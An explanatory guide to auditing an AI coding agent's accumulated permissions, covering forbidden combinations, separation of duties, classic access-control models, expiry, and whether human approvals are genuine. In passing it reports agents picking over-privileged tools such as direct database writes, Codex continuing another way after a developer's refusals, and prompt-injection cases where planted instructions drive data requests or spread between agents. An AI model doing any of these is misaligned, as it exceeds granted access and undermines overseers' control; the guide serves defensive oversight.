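Seven grants form 21 pairs and 35 triples. The release manager's single decision in June added an eighth grant, the permission to publish. It forms a pair with each of the seven older grants and a triple with each of their 21 pairs, which brings the totals to 28 pairs and 56 triples.

An auditor could read all 84 pairs and triples in an afternoon. Twenty grants would produce 1,140 triples alone, which would take 19 hours at a minute each. For longer lists, the auditor therefore has to rely on H or on software that checks it.

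One of the new triples combines merging dependency updates, editing the test and build settings, and publishing releases. An agent with all three permissions can ship a change to customers without involving a second person, though no single approval gave it that ability.

The company could write this into H in several ways:

| Possible member of H | What the powers allow together | Month the audit first fails |
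|---|---|---|
| Merge updates, edit test settings | The agent controls the checks on its own merges | April |
| Merge updates, answer bug reports | The agent handles complaints about updates it merged | May |
| Merge updates, edit test settings, publish releases | A change can reach customers without a second person | June |

If H contains only the triple, the audit passes until June, although two of the three powers have been in place since April. Forbidding the pair in the top row gives warning two months earlier and makes the triple redundant. It would also have been inconvenient on the Friday afternoon in April when the build broke, because someone would have had to apply the fix by hand or suspend the agent's right to merge.

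Withdrawing any one of the three permissions would fix the June failure. Withdrawing the permission to merge would clear all three rows, but it would return dozens of updates to a team that had no time for them.

### Separation of duties

Banks and armies have long required two people for certain jobs. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, trace the idea in computer security to Saltzer and Schroeder. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with observing that a mechanism with two keys is more robust than one with a single key, because "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat it. The rule also protects against accidents, so it is worth having even if nobody suspects the agent.

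Li and colleagues borrow an example from Clark and Wilson in which buying goods takes four steps: ordering the goods, recording the invoice, checking that the goods arrived, and authorizing payment. A company might require at least three people across the four steps and forbid the person who orders the goods from authorizing payment. It could still let the same person place the order and record the invoice. In general, such a policy specifies a sensitive task and a minimum number of people, and no smaller group may together hold all the permissions the task needs.

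Organizations usually enforce the policy by bundling permissions into roles such as "buyer" and "payer" and declaring them mutually exclusive, so that nobody may have both. Li and colleagues warn against confusing this mechanism with the policy. If someone later adds payment authority to the buyer role, one person can both buy and pay without breaking the exclusion. The same can happen to H when an update gives a connector new tools. The company should therefore record the outcome each member of H is meant to prevent, so that a later auditor can check whether it still does.

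Software can quickly check whether anyone holds two mutually exclusive roles. Li and colleagues prove that it is much harder to check the policy directly, or to check whether a set of exclusions enforces it. Both problems are coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty comes partly from the number of possible groups, since a hundred agents form 161,700 groups of three, any of which might together hold everything a task needs. This affects a company that wants to guarantee four independent parties across a large fleet, but not an auditor with one agent and a written H. Li and colleagues note, however, that existing algorithms for a closely related problem work well in practice.

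Timing can also defeat the rule. In the paper's example, Bob places an order, loses the right to order, and then gets the right to authorize payments. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both rights at once. The company's agent could do something similar if the developer took away its access to the test settings a day before the team lead allowed it to merge, because any change it had made to the tests would remain. The auditor should therefore include in G any power the agent has held since the current work began. Li and colleagues suggest closing unfinished tasks when someone loses a permission those tasks involve, or recording who did what in them.

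### Whether the agent could get the missing power later

A pass describes the agent's permissions on one day. The owner may also want to know whether the agent could later obtain a missing power through the company's ordinary rules for passing on permissions. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) states this question mathematically. Its model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might access. Each cell lists the rights that one user or program has over one thing. Commands change the table by adding or removing rights, or by creating or deleting rows and columns. A command may first check that certain rights are present. For instance, one command lets the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it.

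Harrison and colleagues asked whether some sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it. They proved that no procedure can answer this correctly for every system. Their proof builds a table whose commands can imitate any computer program, so that a particular right appears only if the program reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can predict this for all programs.

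Auditors usually ask a narrower question, such as whether a particular agent could ever publish releases. The 1976 theorem doesn't quite cover this, since it concerns whether a right could appear anywhere it wasn't before. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found an error in the original paper's treatment of a narrower version. They then proved that no general procedure can decide whether a named holder could gain a right over a named object either.

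No product can therefore answer the question for every possible set of rules, but a company may still be able to answer it for its own. Harrison and colleagues compare this to programming languages, where no method can detect ambiguity in every possible grammar, but people do prove that particular grammars are unambiguous. Restricting the rules can help. If commands can't create new users or files, a procedure can answer the question, but it would probably take exponential time in the worst cases.

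Simple rules are therefore valuable for their own sake. If the agent can't grant permissions, issue tokens or start sub-agents with their own powers, most of the ways it could gain a new power require action by a person named on the list from step one.

The 1976 paper also suggests that, before giving a right away, the owner remove from the table everyone who could pass it on but is trusted not to, then check whether the right could still spread. The invented company could do this on paper by crossing out the release manager and the hosting administrators. If the agent could still get permission to publish, it has a route that doesn't depend on a decision by any of those people.

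### The take-grant model

Researchers responded to the negative result by studying a fixed and much simpler set of rules called the take-grant model, which goes back to Lipton and Snyder's *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (1977). The model represents users, programs and files as points in a diagram and rights as labeled arrows between them.

*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) uses four rules for how rights can change. A holder with a "take" right over another party can acquire any right that party has, and a holder with a "grant" right can give the other party any right of its own. Holders can also create new parties and remove rights. Software can check whether a given holder could acquire a particular right under these rules, and the time this takes is proportional to the size of the diagram of parties and their rights.

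If every party can act for itself, a right can reach another party when someone already has it and an unbroken chain of take or grant arrows links the two. The arrows can point in either direction, which may surprise an auditor who assumes that permissions flow only from managers to agents.

In a company, a take arrow might mean that the agent can read the folder where a colleague keeps tokens, and a grant arrow might mean that a manager can issue the agent a new token. An auditor could draw this diagram for a small team in about an hour and look for chains of arrows that end at the release role.

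Many chains will be harmless, because the basic test assumes that everyone cooperates. Snyder also calculates the smallest number of parties who must act before a right can move, which he calls the "conspiracy". This number is often more useful to an auditor than a yes or no. If the agent can get the right to publish by acting alone, it effectively has that right already, and the right belongs in G, whereas a second person is still involved if the release manager must also act.

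The model's four rules can't represent many real permissions, such as a right that requires two people's agreement or one that expires on a set date. This may not matter much for a first look at which powers an agent could obtain.

### When every action is permitted

These older models deal with how rights move. An agent can also cause harm without gaining any new right, by combining actions it is already allowed to take. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls this "semantic privilege escalation" and defines it as a series of tool calls that are each authorized but whose combined effect exceeds the intended scope of the agent's authority. The agent exploits no software flaw, and a system that checks one call at a time will allow every call.

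The combined-access audit flags an agent before it does anything that meets the definition of escalation. The company's agent could hold the forbidden triple for a year, use it only for well-tested updates, and never escalate, yet it would fail the audit every month. Some owners will find that annoying, but the alternative is to wait for a bad release.

Chu's definition also depends on somebody knowing the intended scope, and nobody at the invented company knows it. Writing H can settle at least part of that scope before anything goes wrong.

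A good score on a security test is no substitute for the audit. Chu reviewed 116 papers published between January 2021 and April 2026 and found no benchmark that evaluates threats that build up across sessions. A buyer can therefore learn very little from such a score about what an agent will be able to do after six months of approvals.

### Agents that can influence one another

Suppose the company responds to the failed audit by dividing the work. A coding agent merges updates and edits the test settings, while a separate release agent publishes. Neither agent holds the forbidden combination of all three permissions. But the coding agent writes the status page that the release agent reads to decide when to publish.

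*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* maps influence between agents by drawing an arrow from one to another if the first can write something that the second reads. If two agents can message each other directly, it assumes influence in both directions, because even a simple reply can carry instructions. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own powers and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through intermediaries.

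An auditor can use this larger set as G. The coding agent's set now includes publishing, so the audit fails as it did before the company split the work. This approach is deliberately pessimistic, since a status page doesn't give the coding agent full control over releases. If an auditor treated every shared file as granting full control, almost any group of cooperating agents would fail.

The theory reduces the number of arrows by measuring how far apart the agents' powers are within the organization. It arranges resources in a tree, like an organization chart. Two resources that share only the top of the tree are at distance 1/2, and the distance shrinks by a factor of four for each level further down that their branches meet. A multiplier between 1 and 2 then increases the distance for sensitive resources. The company chooses a threshold and ignores arrows whose distance falls below it.

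A system has to meet three conditions. Each agent's effective autonomy must stay within a set distance, which serves as its budget. Someone must have explicitly allowed every remaining arrow. And no agents may form any of several patterns that the theory calls collusion, which can occur without bad intent.

The paper illustrates this with an invented enterprise and a budget of 0.5. One agent can write audit evidence in the operations division and read legal records in the corporate division. The only common ancestor of these resources is the root of the tree, and their multiplier is 1.75, so the distance is 0.875 and this agent alone exceeds the budget.

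Another agent in the example requests a release, and a different agent decides whether to approve it. Each is well within the budget at about 0.22, but they still fail because the requesting agent writes the evidence that the deciding agent reads. The paper calls this "decision manipulation".

The distance measure reflects where resources are in the organization but not what the agent does to them, so the distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero. This weakness matters for the invented company, whose agent edits tests and merges updates in one repository. The same team probably runs the download site, so the agent's most dangerous combination of permissions would span a short distance and could easily stay within the budget. The theory separately flags any single agent that can approve its own access, but only if the security engineer has recorded which approvals control which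 resources. Recording this takes the same kind of thinking as writing H.

The theory also doesn't account for time, so it wouldn't flag Bob. It seems most useful for large organizations with many agents, where nobody can keep track of who reads whose output. For one agent in one small company, a short H is easier to write and more likely to catch the problem.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

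A company can start with two short lists from 2025. The first, Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta," consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An outsider can use prompt injection to get an agent with all three to send out the private data. In an audit based on this list, H has one member, the combination of all three.

Meta's "Rule of Two" is similar but broader. Under it, an agent should have at most two of these three properties during one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised, for example by requiring a person's approval.

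If the company's code and logs are private, its agent has all three parts of the trifecta in May, when it starts reading customers' bug reports and replying to them. It could already read the deployment logs. Under the Rule of Two, the warning comes in March, because the agent merges dependency updates and so takes in material from outside developers and changes the company's code. With either list, the company would have had a warning before June.

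But they would have done so because of planted instructions, and the company's main problem is that no second person is involved. An agent that worked only on employees' changes could pass both lists and still edit the checks, merge and publish alone. An ordinary mistake by the agent could then send customers a bad release.

An agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe. For example, an agent with no private data could read a malicious web page and then damage a public website it is allowed to edit. Counting the properties session by session can also miss attacks like those Chu describes, in which text that an agent saves to its memory affects its actions weeks later. It makes more sense for a permission audit to count everything the agent may do across all its sessions.

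Both lists are still worth adopting because they cover a serious and common danger, and a busy team can apply them in ten minutes. The company would then add the combinations specific to its own work.

### Who writes the list

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* has the security engineer decide which parts of the organization must stay separate. The engineer is a natural choice but may not know relevant facts that other staff do. For example, the support manager knows that customers can complain only through the bug tracker, and the developers know which file controls the tests.

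Whoever would answer for the harm can write down rules in ordinary language, such as "no change reaches customers unless two parties have looked at it". The people who do the work can then list the sets of powers that would make it possible to break each rule. They shouldn't write H alone, because each grant speeds up their own work. The agent shouldn't be able to edit H.

Software can do some of the translation. Chen and Li, in *Constraint Generation for Separation of Duty*, study how to generate role exclusions from a stated policy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends writing permission rules as code, so that an organization can keep old versions and verify the rules before using them. It also proposes "meta-permissions", which govern what an agent may grant to others. These methods help once the company knows what it wants to prevent, but they won't uncover an outcome that nobody thought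 of.

The main weakness of this audit is that it checks only for listed combinations, so an agent can pass while holding a dangerous combination that nobody listed. For example, a company that started using its agent in January might easily not have thought to forbid the same agent from both merging updates and answering bug reports.

One remedy is to ask, at every new grant, what the agent could do tomorrow that it can't do today. For the eighth grant, a reviewer would have to consider 28 new pairs and triples of permissions, which might take half an hour. This review would still miss a danger that requires four permissions together.

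A company can instead list the combinations of permissions an agent may have and reject all others. This automatically blocks combinations nobody foresaw, but it also blocks every harmless new permission until somebody updates the list. The extra work is probably worthwhile for an agent that moves money and excessive for one that tidies up code.

### When the list is too strict

Forbidding the agent to combine publishing with any other permission would exclude seven of the 28 pairs, including publishing and reading the repository. The agent needs that pair to describe what has changed in a release. Under pressure, people will ask for exceptions. Worse, they may let the agent use a colleague's account, which would also make the list from step one wrong.

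Li and colleagues describe a more flexible approach called dynamic separation of duties. The system records who performed each step of each task. A person may be able to perform any of the steps, but can't perform two steps of the same task. A clerk who ordered a printer could authorize payment for a desk that someone else ordered, but not for the printer.

Under this method, the company's agent would keep its rights to merge and to publish, but it couldn't publish changes it had merged itself. The method works well for separate orders and invoices but less well for software releases, which bundle many changes together. If the agent merges most of the updates, nearly every release will contain one of them and need a person's approval. The method also needs a history that the agent can't alter.

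### A second agent or a person

When an agent fails the audit, the company can withdraw a power, move it to another agent, or require a person's approval each time the agent uses it. A second agent costs little and is available at night, but moving a power to it solves the problem only if the two agents are unlikely to fail together.

Suppose the coding agent misses 10 percent of bad updates. The company adds a second copy of the same model as a reviewer, and because the two copies work so similarly, the reviewer misses 80 percent of the bad updates that got past the first. Eight percent of bad updates still reach customers. If a tired person does the review instead and misses 30 percent of bad updates, but their mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, only 3 percent get through. The person is the better second party, even though they miss three times as many bad updates as the model does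 on its own.

These figures are made up, and a company would have to measure the real overlap on its own updates. A person can also repeat the agent's mistakes, particularly if they read only the agent's summary. But the comparison shows why accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a reviewer.

Chu gives more reasons to be cautious about splitting powers between agents. A compromised agent can pass harmful instructions to others in its normal messages. In one experiment the survey describes, a single image given to one agent eventually compromised more than a million others. Signing the messages doesn't prevent this, since they do come from the agent that signed them. Chu suggests using models from different families, because an attack that works on one may fail on another. This helps, but the same false status page can still mislead two unrelated models.

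Two copies of one model can count as two parties for some purposes. If each has its own credentials, a thief who steals one copy's token gets only that copy's permissions. A wrong setting may affect just one copy, and one copy may catch the other's random error. But they count as one party if the danger is a flaw in the model or a planted instruction that both will read. They also count as one if either can give the other orders, or if one employee can change both copies' settings without anyone else's approval.

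The auditor therefore has to name the failure the company fears and ask whether it could affect both copies at once. When an agent can edit checks, merge and publish, the company fears a bad update that looks fine to the model. A second copy might well make the same mistake, so a person should approve each release. If the company wants to stop the agent from closing complaints about its own merges, a different model with separate credentials may be enough, provided it reads the customer's original message. A wrongly closed complaint is also easier to fix than a bad release, and the support manager can check a few each week.

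## Step three: remove unused permissions and set expiry dates

The easiest permissions for a company to take away from an agent are those the agent has stopped using. To find them, an auditor compares the permissions the agent holds with those it has used over some period, such as the last three months. Any unused permission is a candidate for removal.

Some services make this comparison automatically. IAM Access Analyzer, a tool in Amazon's cloud service, shows when each policy was last used and can write a narrower policy from recent activity. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) warns that the result may be too strict. GitHub (2023) released a similar tool for workflows, the automated jobs that test or publish a project's code. For an allow rule on a developer's laptop, the auditor may have to count uses in the agent's session logs.

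Even a policy that fitted its holder well at first needs this check. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (2022) describes how cloud policies deteriorate as employees change teams and new automated services appear.

### How far back to look

A short observation period makes occasionally needed permissions look useless, while a long one leaves useless permissions in place. If an agent needs a permission at random moments, on average r times a year, the chance that it never needs the permission during a period of t years is e^(−rt). For a permission needed twice a year on average, that chance is 61 percent over 90 days and 14 percent over a year. For one needed monthly on average, it is 37 percent over 30 days and 5 percent over 90 days.

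A 90-day audit would therefore flag the twice-a-year permission more often than not, although the agent needs it. Real work is usually less random. If the agent prepares a report every December, an audit in October should look back at least a year before removing access to the report's figures. The company can also use different look-back periods for different permissions.

Emergency permissions are harder to judge by past use. An agent might go three years without rolling back a release, then urgently need to one night, and no sensible review period would reveal that need in advance. Before removing such a permission, the company should check how quickly someone could restore it and how long the company could safely wait. A mistaken removal does little harm if an on-call engineer can restore the permission in five minutes. If only one person can restore it, the company should first appoint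 a deputy to cover that person's leave.

*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) uses an ordinary program's source code to work out which permissions it needs, because logs miss any part of the program that nobody triggered. This is less useful for an agent, which chooses many of its steps while it runs.

### The eight grants at the end of June

Suppose the invented company audits its agent on 30 June and counts how often the agent has used each permission. The counts, like the company, are invented.

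| Grant | Uses in the last 90 days | Uses in the last 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the repository | 2,140 | 730 |
| 2. Run tests | 1,310 | 450 |
| 3. Open pull requests | 118 | 41 |
| 4. Merge dependency updates | 96 | 33 |
| 5. Edit test and build settings | 2 | 0 |
| 6. Read deployment logs | 57 | 0 |
| 7. Answer bug reports | 164 | 88 |
| 8. Publish releases | 3 | 3 |

An audit covering the last 90 days finds nothing to remove, because the agent has used every permission in that time. One covering the last 30 days flags the fifth and sixth grants. Their usage counts for June are the same, so the auditor has to look at why the company granted them. The agent used the fifth to fix the build in April and has no further reason to edit the settings. It used the sixth to read the logs and diagnose crashes, and there will probably be more crashes. The company could remove the fifth grant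 now and let the operations engineer renew the sixth when the next crash happens.

Removing the fifth grant also breaks up the combination of permissions that failed the audit in step two (merging, editing the test settings and publishing), but only by luck. If the agent had changed one build setting a week, all three permissions would have counted as used.

The main limit of this method is that a permission in daily use passes the audit, however dangerous it is. A heavily used permission can even look safer each month. If nobody withdraws the eighth grant when the release manager returns, the agent may go on publishing because it still can. By September, the usage counts would make it look as if the company depends on the grant.

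### What the measurements of excess access counted

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, an October 2026 proposal for permissions that grow and shrink with an agent's work, cites three figures for excess access from studies that measured quite different things. Cloud identities used 1 percent of their permissions, 99.8 percent of 447,000 GitHub workflows had too many permissions, and 6 of 11 language-model agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30 percent of 544 scenarios.

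The proposal takes the 1 percent figure from a blog post by Microsoft (2023) summarizing the company's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023). The report draws on more than 500 risk assessments and recommends Microsoft's own permission-management product. An identity here is any account used by a person or a program. More than half of the identities were "super admins" with every permission on every resource. The major cloud platforms offer over 40,000 permissions, so a super admin who used 400 different ones would still score only 1 percent.

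More than 60 percent of identities had used no permissions in the previous 90 days. Microsoft doesn't explain how it calculated the average, so it is unclear how much these idle accounts lowered it. The figures for programs are more relevant to agents. Programs used less than 5 percent of their permissions, and over 80 percent were inactive. Microsoft's later *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* found that identities used 2 percent of the permissions granted to them in 2023. The gap between permissions granted and used is probably real and large, but the exact percentage is a poor guide to how much a particular company could safely remove.

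The GitHub figure comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), which examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories. At the time, GitHub gave workflows write access by default, and only 0.2 percent of the workflows had a line setting their permissions. The researchers counted the other 99.8 percent as over-privileged without comparing the permissions each workflow held with those it used, so the figure includes any that needed write access. Their data also came only from repositories whose workflows changed the repository or used GitHub's API, so some of that access was probably necessary.

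GitHub now gives workflows read-only access by default in new organizations and repositories, but it did not change existing ones (GitHub, 2023). *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2 percent of workflows still set no permissions. These workflows do not necessarily have write access, because newer repositories may have the read-only default.

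Even a workflow with carefully set permissions can give some steps too much access. *Granite* (2025) explains that GitHub applies permissions to a whole job, so every step gets the permissions that any one step needs. Counting uses for the whole job would miss this, because at least one step uses each permission. The same can happen when several of an agent's tools share one token, so the auditor should count uses for each tool where the logs allow it.

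### When a used permission wasn't needed

The figure for language-model agents concerns which tools they choose, not which permissions they leave unused. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated tasks with six tools each. Any of the six could complete the task, but three had more power than it required. In one task, the agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database, which bypassed the usual checks. The researchers made the first call to each weaker tool fail with a temporary error, to see whether the agent would try again or switch to a more powerful tool.

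The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three weaker ones. The rate was 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Temporary errors made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool without trying a weaker one in 5 tasks, after trying one in 13, and after trying two in 35. All these models are older than today's best, and the tasks deliberately included a temptation that many real tasks lack.

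Still, the result shows another weakness in use counts. If an agent writes to the database whenever the personnel system is slow, the log will show regular use of the database permission, and the auditor will leave it in place. For a powerful permission, the auditor should therefore read a few of the logged uses and check whether the agent could have done the same work with a weaker one.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested eight models after adding a note to each tool's description that gave its level of access and a cost from 1 to 10. This lowered the rate of over-privileged tool selection by up to 19.3 percentage points, while notes in the same format about response times didn't help. On most models, though, the access notes mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the agent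 had tried the weaker ones.

Adding an instruction to prefer the least access worked better. In the best case, it raised the share of tasks that the agent completed without any powerful tool from 18.8 to 51.1 percent. That is a big improvement for a few words of text, but almost half the tasks were still either unfinished or done with more power than necessary. Parkinson and colleagues recommend using the notes to complement enforced limits.

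### Regular reviews and expiry dates

The traditional remedy for excess access is recertification, in which someone periodically confirms that each permission is still needed. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards agency's catalog of safeguards, includes reviews of both accounts and privileges. The privilege review, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Review of User Privileges*, requires an organization to check that privileges are still needed and to reassign or remove them if necessary. NIST lets each organization decide how often to do this, but FedRAMP, the US government's approval program for cloud services, requires a review at least once a year at its High level, according to Cloudaware's *AC-6(7) Review of User Privileges*.

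A year is too long for the invented company, whose agent received all eight grants in six months. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page updated in October 2026, lists versions of NIST's safeguards for single agents and for groups of agents, but only as proposals.

A review of only the current list can also miss how the list has changed. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, studied accounts used by programs in a large installation of Microsoft's Azure cloud and found persistent patterns of escalation that a snapshot doesn't reveal. Reviewers should therefore see the previous list next to the current one.

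With recertification, a permission stays in force if the review never happens. Expiry by default ends the permission unless someone renews it. NIST already has such a rule for temporary and emergency accounts. According to STIG Viewer's *Automated Temporary and Emergency Account Management*, a system should remove or disable them after a set time "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator". For the company's agent, the permission to edit the build settings could have ended that Friday night, and the permission to publish could end on the morning the release manager returns.

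The elastic-privilege proposal uses much shorter periods. An agent permanently holds a small set of permissions and borrows others on a lease. In the paper's example, the longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the permission's power. Reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administering 9, so the agent can borrow read access for an hour, write access for 20 minutes and administrative access for just under 7 minutes. Borrowing also uses a budget that refills over time, and the agent can save budget by returning a permission early.

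In a short simulation of this effect, an agent has to repair a failing build. It borrows read access for 6 minutes to find the fault, adds write access for 6 minutes to fix it, then returns both. This uses 93 units of its budget. If the agent had borrowed both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would have used 240 units and held write access more than three times as long. The numbers are illustrative, and whether real agents would plan this way is an open question.

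Under the proposal, the system also reviews which permissions the agent holds permanently. It suggests removing any that the agent hasn't used during the review period. If the agent has borrowed the same permission for many recent tasks, the system suggests making it permanent, but the owner must decide, because frequent use doesn't show that permanent access is safe.

Expiry dates are most effective against forgotten access and old stolen tokens. They do much less to prevent harm while a permission is still valid, since an agent can publish a bad release or disclose a private file within seconds.

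### Permissions computed for each task

A stricter approach is to set permissions separately for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, from September 2026, tests a system that applies three checks before the agent starts. A fixed ceiling limits the permissions each department can have. A small language model then reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. Finally, rules remove forbidden combinations of permissions.

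The test used 600 invented tasks from a fictional company with six departments and 15 possible permissions. The model learned from 500 tasks, and the main results come from the other 100. Each permission counted for 1, 2 or 3 points depending on its risk, so an agent with all 15 had 31 points of exposure. On average, the department ceilings alone removed 27.9 percent of that exposure, and the ceilings combined with the model's predictions removed 84.4 percent. The rules on combinations removed nothing more, because the model never granted a forbidden combination in this test.

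These percentages are measured against an agent with every permission in the company, which is worse than many real setups. The measure also counts removing permissions that the task needed as an improvement, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 percent. Compared with an agent limited by its department's ceiling, the predictions still removed 78.3 percent of the remaining exposure.

But 23 percent of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. The study's preset standard for real use required that fewer than 10 percent of tasks lose a needed permission and that average precision (the share of predicted permissions that were correct) be at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model tested for comparison, withheld a needed permission in 11 percent of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42 percent. The small model's figures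 at the same settings were 21 and 23 percent.

Every task in the data was also legitimate, so the study didn't test whether an attacker who can influence the task description could get the model to grant too much. Without the model, the rules on combinations did reduce the ceilings of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 percent, but they blocked 6 to 31 percent of those departments' legitimate tasks. Most of the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions in a forbidden combination.

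For now, the system seems better suited to helping an auditor than to blocking work. The company could run the predictions alongside its agent for a month and review any permission the agent holds but the model rarely predicts it will need. Unlike a use count, this would flag permissions the agent uses often but doesn't need.

### Events that should trigger a review

Some permission changes are too important to leave until the next scheduled review. The most urgent are new permissions to publish releases or give others access, because the holder can do serious damage the same day. A holder who can give others access can also make the list from step one wrong without any further decision by a person. The company should repeat the test from step two for these permissions and set an expiry date before they take effect.

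The auditor should review permissions when the model changes, because the existing use counts come from the old model. The auditor should start a new count on the day of the change and remove unused permissions before the new model begins work.

When an agent's owner leaves or changes jobs, the reasons for its permissions may be lost. NIST's account rules, in the copy published by Open Security Architecture, call for coordinating account management with departures and transfers. STIG Viewer's *Automated System Account Management* describes automatic notices to account managers when someone leaves or transfers. Those notices normally concern the person's own accounts, so the company also has to record which agents each person is responsible for. The new owner should then reapprove each permission or let it expire.

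The end of a task is the most common trigger for removing a permission and the easiest to miss, because nothing visibly changes. If the company tracks its work in tickets, it can tie the permission to the ticket, so that closing the ticket revokes the permission. Open-ended work, such as answering bug reports, has no final ticket, so the company has to rely on an expiry date instead.

### The cost in approval prompts

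Shorter grants mean more requests for approval. If an agent does 50 tasks a day and 23 percent of them lack a needed permission, someone gets eleven or twelve extra requests a day. According to the elastic-privilege proposal, users under this pressure are likely to approve broad access, which would undo much of the benefit.

The company can avoid most of this by choosing which permissions expire. If all eight grants ended every night, someone would have to renew them each working morning, which is about 170 approvals a month. If the agent needed approval only each time it edited the settings or published, its June activity would have required three. It can keep standing permission to read the repository and run the tests, with an occasional check that it still needs them.

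Grouping requests also helps. In another simulation in the elastic-privilege paper, a planted instruction makes an agent ask for one private repository after another. Once the budget can't cover the next one, the system combines 22 requests into a single question for the owner. A request for 22 private repositories should look odd even to a busy person when the job is only to summarize bug reports. The paper recommends that the system write the explanation from its own records, because the planted instruction could also control the agent's account of what it needs.

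The permission to merge dependency updates is still a problem. The agent used it 33 times in June, and requiring approval each time would bring back much of the work that led the team lead to grant it. A monthly expiry date would be less trouble, but the team lead would probably renew the permission every month because the agent uses it. To reduce the risk from this permission, the company has to narrow what the agent may merge or give the job to someone else.

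## Step four: test whether the approvals are real reviews

Expiry dates help only if the person who renews a permission thinks about the request. The invented company could set its agent's publishing right to expire every month, and the release manager could renew it each time without reading anything. So the auditor has to check the approvals as well as the permissions.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, encountered the same problem in recruitment. Employers argued that their hiring software involved meaningful human review because managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates. But the ICO often saw signs that managers were "rubber-stamping" the lower scores or not intervening at all.

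### What an approval log should contain

An approval log by itself shows only that someone using a certain account clicked "yes" at a certain time. That person may have read the request, approved it because it looked vaguely familiar, or clicked just to close the window. To tell which, the auditor needs to know what the person saw, how long they took to decide, and how often they refuse requests.

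The log should keep the exact text of each prompt, because a reviewer can judge only what is on the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that 31 of the 290 incident reports it examined involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. When a request runs a script, the log should include a copy of the script as it was at the time. The log should also record whether a person or a saved rule answered each prompt, or the auditor may count thousands of automatic approvals as reviews.

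Decision time should run from the moment the prompt appears to the click. A two-second approval of a long command can't have involved much reading. A long delay proves far less. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Yet the median time between the opening of a request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Presumably the requests spent most of those hours in a queue. (The agents' code may also have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.)

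The 97 percent approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of requests. Anthropic earlier reported a rate of 93 percent, and nobody can tell from the two figures whether the requests became safer or the users became less attentive.

The ICO's *Human review*, a guide for auditing AI systems, recommends giving reviewers a manageable caseload and logging their reasons whenever they override the system. A brief explanation shows the auditor what the reviewer noticed. The log should also cover what the agent did after a refusal. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The developer felt that it had worked around the refusals.

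### How much reviewers miss

The best measurement of how well people review permission prompts comes from Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of a real one. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic then gave the same commands to Claude Code's automatic classifier. It published the totals and the figures for the two kinds of disagreement between tester and classifier. The figures for the two kinds of agreement can be calculated by subtraction.

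| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the commands that should have alarmed them, and the classifier caught 89 percent. The testers' rate fell to about 5 percent in long sessions, but fatigue explains only part of the problem, because about five in six testers approved such a command even early on.

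The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so a company's staff may do better than 13.6 percent. Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

Developers' accounts also suggest that approval prompts get little attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools. Only 20 percent logged or audited what their agents did.

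Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent still often approved some kind of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the others. With about a hundred people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Code review is a poor substitute for checking actions in any case, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

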